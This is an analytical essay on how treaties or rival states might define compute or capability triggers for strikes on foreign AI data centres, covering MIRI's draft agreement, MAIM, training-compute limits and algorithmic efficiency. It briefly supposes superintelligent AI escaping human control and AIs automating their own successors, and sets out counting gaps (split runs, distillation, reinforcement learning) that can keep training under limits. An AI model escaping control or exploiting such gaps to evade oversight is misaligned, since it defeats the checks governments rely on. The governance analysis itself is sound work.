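# Defining which AI training activity would justify a military strike

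## What a trigger for a strike has to do, and who has proposed one

Since 2023, several writers on AI risk and national security have argued that states should be ready, as a last resort, to destroy data centres in other countries to stop certain kinds of AI training. Some fear that a system far more capable than people would escape human control, whoever built it, while others fear that the first state to own such a system would dominate all the rest. In either case, a threat to strike needs a trigger, which is the condition that supposedly justifies force once it is met. A red line is a trigger that the threatening state has announced to the state it hopes to deter.

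From satellite images of a large new data centre in another country, a government's analysts can identify the power supply and estimate roughly how many chips the site could hold. The government also has to decide whether the work inside is forbidden, which is harder. The chips might be training a new AI model, answering questions for millions of users of an old one, or running scientific simulations, and the buildings would look much the same from above.

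### What the chips are doing

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets those numbers by repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring the error and adjusting the numbers slightly. A first large training run, mostly on text, gives the model its general abilities. Post-training is any training after that run. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running a trained model to produce answers or actions without changing it.

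Two units that look alike measure different things. Training compute, in FLOP, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Computing speed, in FLOP/s, is the number of operations a chip or group of chips can do each second. The relation is that of distance travelled to speed. Analysts often express speed in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip: one H100-equivalent is 989 trillion half-precision operations a second (half-precision numbers take up 16 bits each). A cluster is a set of AI chips connected so that they can work on one job. For a single job,

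training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running time.

Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 1,000 H100s would perform about 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. Ten thousand such chips would reach the same total in three days, and a hundred would need 300. A limit on training compute would therefore cover different activity from a limit on cluster size. An outsider can, at least in principle, count the chips, but needs records, inspectors or spies to learn how long they have spent on one job.

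### Strikes to enforce a treaty

The best-known proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the most advanced AI development. His TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) called for an international moratorium, with a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. The ceiling would be lowered over the years as training methods improved. If intelligence showed a country outside the agreement building a cluster of AI chips, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. After critics accused him of calling for nuclear attack, he replied that he had meant conventional weapons. He said he had stated the threat bluntly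 because a state that wrongly expected the allies to back down might end up in a war by mistake.

Yudkowsky's article forbids large training runs, but its trigger for an airstrike is the construction of a cluster, which he treats as sufficient evidence of a large training run. That may be reasonable if every large cluster is supposed to be shut down or supervised, but it is much less reasonable if ordinary companies build them every month.

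In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, tied the trigger more closely to hardware. They suggested that nobody should hold more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that force should be kept in reserve against a state that refuses. In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a model treaty based on the same idea, the MIRI draft agreement. It caps training compute, requires monitoring of clusters above a set size, and provides for action against states whose training breaks the limits.

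### Strikes to stop a rival

A second group of proposals needs no treaty. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that no great power would let a rival build it unopposed, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each side would deter the other by threatening sabotage, which could escalate from covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney reads the paper as also covering strikes on energy infrastructure.

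Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe the conduct that invites sabotage in several ways, none of which specifies what an analyst should look for in a satellite image. Their abstract refers to a state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". Elsewhere the target is "destabilizing AI projects", or a state that seeks an AI monopoly while risking a loss of control. An appendix lists highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as critical capabilities. An aggressive bid is an intention, and "destabilizing" describes an effect on the balance of power that depends partly on how frightened the rivals are. Someone has to test a model to find out whether it is skilled in virology.

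Hendrycks later gave a more concrete example, "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research", which is quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He calls this an intelligence recursion, since the AIs would be designing their own successors, and he expects it to take months and to be visible enough to disrupt. This trigger is at least an activity that happens in a place over a period of time.

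The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the most recent proposal, *Superpowers and AGI*, on 27 August 2026. Its author is Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. His threshold is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that reaches human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. He describes four phases, in which both superpowers pursue AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it alone, or both have it. In the passages on intervention that TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes, he treats sabotage and cyberattack as milder options and "kinetic attacks", meaning missiles and bombs, as the most dangerous. His options include preventive strikes before China has AGI and strikes afterwards.

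Stokes's proposal is less settled than press coverage suggested. He declines to judge whether or when AGI will come and merely stipulates a world in which it is imminent or already exists, though Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, told readers of the news site Futurism that he assumes AGI is inevitable. He names a goal but is even more tentative about the trigger, which he leaves others to define. He recommends a scenario exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene", and at an online event a week after publication he said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action. He also concedes that the arrival of AGI may be "neither discrete nor observable", in which case his four phases would run together.

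Others criticised the same gap. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called it reckless to strike data centres over uses they might or might not have in future. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers*, a commentary in the Chinese state press, went further, arguing that once any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids can count as a "strategic threat", no digital infrastructure is safe. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument holds for any trigger that refers to what a facility could become.

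### Why a treaty and a rivalry need different lines

Parties to a treaty can agree on a limit well below the point of danger, even though it forbids many activities that would have been safe. They can choose the limit because it is easy to check, and they can exchange declarations and admit inspectors. If a member state hides a cluster it had promised to declare, that breach is evidence about what it intends.

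Rival states have not promised each other any limits on AI training. Building a large data centre is lawful and common, and a state threatening a strike has to rely on its own satellites and spies. Its threat also has to be credible, and few people would believe it would risk war with a nuclear power over an ordinary training run. It therefore tends to set its trigger closer to the point of real danger, which is also the hardest point to detect from outside.

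Yudkowsky's original case falls between the two. His coalition has a treaty, but the state it would bomb has not signed it, so that state owes no declarations and admits no inspectors. The coalition must therefore enforce the treaty's limit using only the evidence a rival could gather, and a numerical limit that works well among members may be nearly useless against that state.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

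MIRI's essay on MAIM offers a checklist, drawn from the general literature on deterrence, that applies to both kinds of threat. Deterrence, in this account, means imposing a cost on an action so as to make it less attractive. It works only if:

1. the other state cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line;
2. the deterring state can monitor the red line;
3. it can communicate the red line clearly;
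4. the other state believes that it is able to carry out the threat;
5. the other state believes that it is willing to;
6. the threatened cost outweighs what the other state stands to gain;
7. the other state responds to costs and benefits at all.

MIRI illustrates the scheme with Taiwan. The United States is deliberately unclear about how it would respond to a Chinese invasion, but the implicit red line is the start of a large-scale attack, which everyone would notice.

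The first three conditions concern the line itself, and the other four concern weapons, resolve and temperament. But a badly drawn line can spoil the later conditions as well, which a little arithmetic makes plain. Let G be what a state expects to gain by breaking the limit and C the cost of being struck. Let p be the chance of a strike if it breaks the limit, and q the chance of a strike if it complies. A state that weighs costs and benefits will comply only if

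G < (p − q) × C.

Suppose a violator faces an 80 per cent chance of attack, while a compliant state faces a 30 per cent chance because observers make mistakes. Violating then raises the chance of attack by only 50 percentage points, so the expected loss it adds is half the damage a strike would do. If the two chances are equal, even the threat of a devastating attack deters nothing, because complying makes a state no safer. The formula is a simplification, since a strike may also take away the gain from violating and leaders do not reason in expected values. But it shows that deterrence depends on distinguishing violators from compliant states, which discussions of resolve and munitions tend to leave out.

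Four tests for a trigger follow from the checklist.

The trigger must be observable (condition 2). This requirement is stricter for force than for diplomacy, because the government has to be confident enough that the trigger has been crossed to attack and to defend the decision afterwards.

The other state must cross the line early enough for others to act. Condition 1 requires the line to lie between the state and the thing feared, and condition 4 requires that there still be something to prevent. A government needs time to detect and confirm the crossing, issue a warning and decide whether to strike. If that takes a month, a line that the other state crosses only a week before it succeeds is too late.

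The trigger must not lead to strikes on permitted computing. MIRI does not list this requirement separately, but it follows from conditions 3, 6 and 7, because a state can comply with a limit only if it knows what it may still do, and has a reason to comply only if q stays low.

The last test is whether the trigger stays valid over time. As methods improve, algorithmic efficiency rises, meaning that a given amount of training compute produces more capability. Developers can then reach the dangerous activity before crossing a line that they would once have crossed first, and the trigger fails condition 1 even though its announced wording is the same.

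These tests conflict. A low limit on chips gives early warning but also covers a lot of harmless work. Nearly everyone would be exempt if the trigger were proven dangerous capability, but that would leave hardly any time to act.

### The 2025 dispute over whether anyone could see the line

MIRI used its checklist to argue that MAIM fails, especially in its choice of red line. MIRI objects to using an intelligence recursion as the red line partly because of timing. It thinks that waiting until a rival deploys AIs that can run their own research means responding at the last possible moment. The gap between acceptable uses, such as autonomous programming, and a decisive weapon may be very short.

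The other part of the complaint is that there may be no single moment when a state crosses the line. Each generation of AI systems helps its makers a little more, so a state can approach full automation in steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Writers on deterrence call this salami slicing. Moving the line back to the capabilities that make a recursion possible does not help much, because developers cannot predict well how good their next model will be at a given task. A model built to be the best programmer will probably also be better at AI research, whether or not anyone intended it. Post-training can also add abilities after the evaluators have finished, as can software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A foreign intelligence service would be even less able than the developers to predict what a system can do.

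MIRI also found circular reasoning in the plan. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs those inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

Other critics raised related objections. Jason Ross Arnold warned that rivals would have a poor view of each other's progress and that sudden jumps in capability could catch them off guard. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation feared that bad intelligence would lead to premature attacks. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that retaliation would be as reliable, or attacks as easy to attribute, under MAIM as under nuclear deterrence. They also questioned whether one state could pull decisively ahead when the United States and China were probably only months apart.

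In September, Hendrycks and his co-author Adam Khoja answered these critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). David Abecassis of MIRI had suggested that a recursion might finish in days or weeks. They reply that most projections give months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. No one has observed a complete recursion, so both timelines are forecasts, and a government would take a large risk by relying on the slower one.

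On visibility, they reply that Arnold and Rehman's complaint applies to any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that poor information would push frightened states towards early attack in any case, and that MAIM at least adds a ladder of warnings and a push for verification. This has some force as an argument for MAIM over no framework at all, but it gives less support to recursion as a trigger. If analysts cannot tell a recursion from a busy software company, a state could strike the company by mistake and harm the people inside, whether or not it was following MAIM.

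Their boldest reply is that deterrence does not require announcing precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. But this example does not answer the objection about observability. Everyone would notice a blackout across half a continent, and the only uncertainty is how bad it must be to trigger a response. With a recursion, it would also be unclear whether the event had happened.

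Hendrycks and Khoja offer an answer to the circularity MIRI describes. States would start with ambiguous lines and clarify them in continuing talks. If talks failed, early and limited sabotage would show a rival that it had crossed a line. This is plausible for the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, but a missile strike is a poor way to clarify a line. A corrupted training run costs the developer money and serves as a warning, and the developer can go back to a saved copy if the judgement behind the sabotage was wrong.

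The two sides are closer than the tone of their exchange suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja reject a bare threshold such as "AGI" as too empty to shape a rival's expectations, which fits Stokes's report of the following year. They also allow that recursion may be too close to superintelligence to work as a trigger, in which case states should commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins, backed by verification. MIRI wants earlier lines from the start, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, and admits that they would delay some of the benefits of AI. These lines suit MIRI's aim of halting the whole enterprise, and they also refer to things that can be counted. Treaty drafters have most often tried to count training compute.

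## Setting a limit on training compute

Analysts estimate training compute either from the model or from the hardware. For a dense model, which uses all of its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on every piece of text, the estimate from the model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A token is a word or part of a word. When the model predicts a token, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the parameters then takes about twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations, which matter more when the training texts are very long.

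Training a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP (6 × 70 billion × 2.4 trillion). The earlier hardware formula, which multiplies chips, speed and running time, gives the same total for a 30-day training run on 1,000 H100s at 40 per cent of their rated speed.

The formula is harder to apply to real models. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to DeepSeek's technical report. With 37 billion parameters, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion would give a figure 18 times too high. DeepSeek also reported about 2.7 million chip-hours for the main training run. An outsider who knew that number but had to guess whether the chips ran at 25 or 50 per cent of their half-precision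 speed, or somewhere in between, would estimate between 2.4 and 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP. For a run a third of that size, the same uncertainty would leave it unclear whether the total was above or below 10^24.

### The proposed bans

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for controlling AI hardware by international agreement and found that only four named a compute limit. The lowest is in MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Another of the four, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposes a "pause button" for large training runs. The other two are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised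 2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Monitoring, reporting or licensing from | Separate rule for post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft agreement) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Ban above 10^23 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence for changes that raise capability |
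| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP, including compute used to run the model | 10^25 FLOP | None given |

Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 only as an example of an initial ceiling, and a developer that crossed it would face "higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap, who worked on both papers, nevertheless lists it as a ban in the later one.

The lowest and highest proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The cluster in the example above would need about 80 years to reach 10^27. The limits differ partly because they are meant to prevent different things. Aguirre intends his cap to prevent runaway superintelligence, and concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to stop less extreme but still very disruptive systems unless the limit is quite low. Scher and colleagues want to halt development earlier, before anyone builds an AI that could automate AI research.

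They would rather limit what a trained model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and nobody knows at what scale dangerous abilities would appear. They think a limit set too high could be catastrophic, so they chose one below the level at which they expect danger with 2025 algorithms, to leave some room for better algorithms.

That puts the ban below models that already exist. Scher and colleagues put training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and they count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025. As precedent they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships they had already built. AI models are harder to scrap because developers have released the parameters of many of them, and anyone may have a copy.

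The draft therefore lets people keep using the old models but restricts changes to them through a separate limit of 10^23 on post-training. Any training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training, and the compute already used on the model does not count toward the limit. The drafters' commentary presents this limit as a rule for old models, but the article itself bans "any post-training run" above the limit, which would cover new models too.

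Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in about a week using 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed. The same chips would take two years to reach the level at which training is banned. Scher and colleagues reason that hobbyists will not cross 10^22 by accident and that models of that size have so far seemed harmless. They also want treaty officials to see enough medium-sized runs to notice if algorithms improve despite the restrictions. Above this level, a developer has to hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.

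### The same unit in ordinary law

Governments have used training compute thresholds for milder purposes. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts, but the order is no longer in force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10^26. In California, developers above that threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish a safety framework.

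A company could train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP in Europe without taking on any systemic-risk duties. The MIRI draft agreement would ban the same run, which is five times its limit of 10^24 FLOP. California's threshold is 100 times higher than MIRI's limit.

When Aguirre proposed a limit of 10^27, it was larger than any training run to date. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of models, estimated that xAI's Grok 4 of July 2025 took about 5 × 10^26, half the proposed limit. The leading companies seldom publish figures for their newest models, but in 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs were growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that pace, they would have passed 10^27 around the start of 2026. This is only an extrapolation, but some models may now exceed Aguirre's limit.

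### What goes into the total

The easiest counting problem is how to treat different number formats. Chips can work with numbers of 8, 16 or 32 bits, and they are roughly twice as fast with 8 bits as with 16. If an 8-bit operation counted as half an operation, a developer could perform twice as many before reaching the limit. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 1.5 × 10^24 8-bit operations would therefore break the ban, although it is equivalent to only 0.75 × 10^24 16-bit operations. This rule makes it harder for outside analysts to estimate whether a run is over the limit. H100-equivalents measure 16-bit speed, so an analyst who assumes 16-bit training when the developer used 8 bits may count only half the true total.

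The draft's definitions and its article on training contain no rule for adding together the compute used in several runs. Suppose a developer trains a new model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and follows it with ten rounds of post-training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. The total is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, yet no single run exceeds the limit that applies to it. In a state that has joined the treaty, inspectors could refuse the runs, because each one needs their approval. But an accusation that a state outside the treaty had exceeded the limit in this way would depend on the missing rule.

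California's law fills this gap by also counting the compute the developer uses for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a technical way to count compute across a model's whole training, which James Petrie and colleagues proposed in 2024. A secure processor next to each chip would issue a receipt for every intermediate result. An inspector could then follow the receipts back to the model's random starting point and add up the operations. The hardware still needed several years of research.

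The draft lists reinforcement learning as a training activity but does not specify how much of the process to count. The model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. Its parameters are then adjusted using some of those attempts, which takes about six. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model generates a trillion tokens of attempts and learns from the best tenth. Generation takes 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and learning about 4 × 10^22. Learning alone is well under the post-training limit of 10^23, but the two together come to 1.8 × 10^23, which exceeds it. The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", which probably covers both, but an accused state would have a strong incentive to read it narrowly.

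Synthetic data, meaning training text that another model has written, creates a similar gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. If a model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens and a model with 8 billion parameters trains on them, the training takes about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, while writing the tokens uses about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. A recital in the EU AI Act says that the cumulative total includes synthetic data generation. MIRI's definition of a training run does not mention it, although MIRI lists data generation elsewhere among the methods used to create frontier models. Treaty officials could leave distillation off their list of approved techniques, but that list applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP.

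A limit could also count the compute used to train the larger model, since much of the ability came from that training. Almost any model that learned from a frontier system would then be over the limit, including models that picked up AI-written text from the open web. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model, provided that the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

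Exemptions make the legality of a training run depend on an official's judgment of its purpose, not just on the amount of compute. The draft allows the treaty's technical agency to permit safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that its director considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP. The United States and China can each veto an exemption. A medical model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would therefore be a violation unless the agency permitted it, and a state outside the treaty has no obvious way of getting permission.

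### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Counting training compute is worthwhile only if the total is a reasonable guide to danger. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that it was a poor guide. In her view, the relation between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and researchers overestimated their ability to predict which abilities would appear at which scale. She also pointed out that no deployed model had yet reached the American reporting level of 10^26, and argued that the rule therefore addressed imagined future risks and ignored the models people were using.

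One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that much smaller models such as Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later. Applied to the developers' parameter and token counts, the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama 3 8B. A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would therefore have blocked Falcon but allowed the stronger Llama model.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler published the standard defence in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), two months before Hooker's essay. They accepted that compute was an imperfect proxy, but argued that it correlates with capability, that developers can measure it early in a model's lifecycle, and that others can verify it. They considered it the best metric for an initial filter, a cheap test that picks out the models that need a closer look. They wanted regulators to follow it with evaluations and risk assessments,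 and not to rely on compute alone to decide what a developer has to do.

Hooker and her opponents were partly addressing different questions. The Falcon example is a serious objection to a compute threshold if regulators must rank individual models by danger, but much less serious if they only need a short list that is unlikely to leave out the most dangerous ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that a short list is practical because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, each does so once or twice a year, and everyone below the threshold escapes the burden.

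Al Ramiah and colleagues want compute to be the main trigger for a pause, not just a filter. They argue that capability tests find the dangers testers thought of, while the worst failures may be ones nobody anticipated. A compute limit stops the run before a model that could fail in this way exists. They would use capability tests to adjust the limit over time. This is a good argument for having some precautionary limit, but it is less useful for choosing the number, since unknown dangers could lie on either side of it.

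Since 2024, a limit on training compute has also become more likely to miss capable models. Developers now get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem, which uses inference compute and adds nothing to the training total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that teaching a model to do this can take very little extra training compute. It suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. With equal weights, a model with a tenth of the training compute and ten times the inference compute would get the same score. This measure may describe capability better, but the score would depend on how long the user lets the model run, and it could rise years after training ended.

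None of the laws surveyed in *Beyond Training* (2026) attaches a duty to inference. The paper also repeats four ways, identified by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, that a model can reach frontier capability below a training limit: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model, and running it for longer than usual. All are ordinary engineering methods, so a developer could end up below the limit without trying to avoid it. Aguirre addresses inference by counting the compute used to produce an output toward his cap of 10^27 and by setting a separate limit on how fast a system may run. He still calls total computation a "very imperfect" proxy, because it stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk.

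MIRI researcher Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a training limit works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters to train and any model a developer can train below the limit stays harmless. He expects better algorithms to erode both conditions, and thinks longer inference and training spread over many small sites may do so too.

### When the consequence is a strike

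Under the MIRI draft agreement, the parties assume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the treaty's training limits, such as the 10^24 FLOP threshold, without authorisation. Another article allows them to act on credible evidence of activities with that aim, including by military action against AI hardware. Because of the assumption, an attacker would not have to prove the intent behind a training run that crossed the threshold. Crossing it does not automatically lead to a strike, because force has to be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the parties must first try milder measures such as sanctions.

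This avoids a real difficulty, since satellites cannot detect intent. It also means that a state outside the treaty which trains a large medical model without permission falls under the same presumption as one trying to build a superintelligence. The presumption may also apply to smaller runs, because it covers unauthorised work that breaks "the limits described in Article IV", and that article also forbids runs above 10^22 FLOP without the inspectors' approval. On that reading, the presumption could begin at a hundredth of the compute level at which the ban applies. A treaty that refers to bombing should not leave the threshold open to interpretation.

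Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter, and their defence does not extend to a rule that treats the compute total as sufficient grounds for an attack. A filter can be crude because someone looks more closely afterwards, and a company picked out by mistake loses some time on paperwork. A government that attacks on the compute total alone leaves out the closer look that justified using compute. The total could still be a reason to demand an inspection, or one part of the case for force.

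Timing is also a problem, because a developer breaks a limit on total compute only towards the end of a run, which can be very soon after it starts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of rated speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. By the time a government had confirmed the violation, the developer could have finished the model and copied it elsewhere. Barnett notes that the parameters of the top open models take up about a terabyte, that a few chips may be enough to run a model whose training needed tens of thousands, and that nobody can reliably verify the deletion of every copy. Bombing the cluster would prevent the next run but would not eliminate the finished model. To stop the run itself, the attacker would have to strike before the total passed the limit, relying on a forecast that it would. Inspectors who read the training code beforehand could make that forecast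 with some confidence, but it is doubtful that outsiders could, as they may not be able to observe the total at all.

The accused state would also have to get the benefit of any doubt about the count. A wrong guess about utilisation or number format can change an estimate by a factor of two. In the reinforcement learning example, including the compute used to generate attempts more than quadrupled the total. To be sure that a run had broken a limit of 10^24 FLOP on any reasonable method of counting, an analyst would need an estimate several times higher, perhaps close to 10^25. A coalition could accept this openly by keeping the ban at 10^24, responding to smaller breaches with inspections and sanctions, and considering force only above 10^25. A determined state could then train models between the two thresholds. In 2025 that would have been tolerable, because anyone could already download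 models from that range, including DeepSeek-R1. It would remain tolerable only as long as training with 10^25 FLOP did not produce a much more capable model than it did then.

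## Keeping the limit valid as algorithms improve

A fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP permits more capable models every year, because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising as developers find better training methods and better data. If it triples in a year, a developer who still spends the full 10^24 gets a model that would have taken 3 × 10^24 the year before. Analysts call the adjusted figure effective compute:

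effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a chosen starting date.

A treaty limit applies to training compute, but a model's capability follows effective compute more closely.

### How fast efficiency rises

For some time the standard figure was a threefold gain each year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The paper fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, covering only the first large training run. It falsely assumed that all developers were equally skilled at any given date, and a later interval for its estimate runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives two other figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, and a study of open-model prices found threefold after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

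More recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, based on 38 benchmarks. To estimate how much extra compute alone improves capability, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. They attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods and data. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain a year, with a range from 1 (no gain) to 50. The range is wide because the results differ between families. Two of them imply gains of four- and fivefold, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold, and the researchers could not explain why.

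MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures something narrower, how quickly other developers can reach a level of ability with less compute once one developer has reached it. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, the analyst found the models from 2023 to 2025 that matched the score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed falls sixteenfold a year on the median line and almost sixtyfold on a weighted average. The analyst's overall guess was twentyfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

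The individual lines run from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that a few unusual models have a large effect. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* blamed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The analyst left both out and still got a median of 16-fold, though the weighted average dropped to 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection and agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catch-up progress, but still argued that later models look better partly because developers tune them to the benchmarks.

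The two then compared forecasts. Training DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The critic expected that within a year some model would nearly match its score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and gave an 80 per cent interval of 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. The MIRI draft agreement would forbid a training run of DeepSeek's size, but inspectors could approve one of 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Even someone who thought the sixtyfold figure exaggerated expected that after one year of progress, a model with DeepSeek's abilities could be trained with less compute than the limit.

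The figures differ mainly because they measure different things. The threefold estimate leaves out post-training, which has since become a large source of improvement. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data, although distillation makes catching up easier. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which reviews all these estimates, suggests that most of the gain may come from better data, including text written by other models. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50, and it warns that this guess could change from day to day.

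### When the gap closes

Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used 500 times the compute that the MIRI draft agreement allows. If efficiency grows by a constant factor each year, a developer can reproduce its abilities within the limit after

years = log 500 ÷ log (annual gain).

| Annual gain | Basis | Years to close the gap | Counting from July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 5.7 | early 2031 |
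| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 3.5 | around the end of 2028 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 2.7 | spring 2028 |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 2.2 | autumn 2027 |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 1.5 | early 2027 |

The last two rows fit this question best in one respect, since they describe developers matching a model that already exists. They should not be extrapolated much further, because distillation needs a larger model as a teacher. If a treaty stopped all larger training runs, this source of progress would end as the small models approached the capability of the best old ones.

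Every row also assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Ho and colleagues state this assumption and say they lack the data to test it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compares versions of its model with and without savings that vary with the size of the run, and concludes that the variation is negligible.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption by experiment. They trained small language models and removed recent improvements, one at a time and then together. The improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain in total. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested brought the total to less than a hundredfold, while the older statistical work implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

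Most of the missing gain appeared when they varied the size of the models. They compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. In their runs, the transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold to 29-fold as performance improved. Extrapolating to the scale of typical 2023 models, about 10^22 FLOP, they estimate that switching to transformers gives a gain of about 350-fold. That switch and a better balance between model size and amount of data together account for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct (measured in logarithms).

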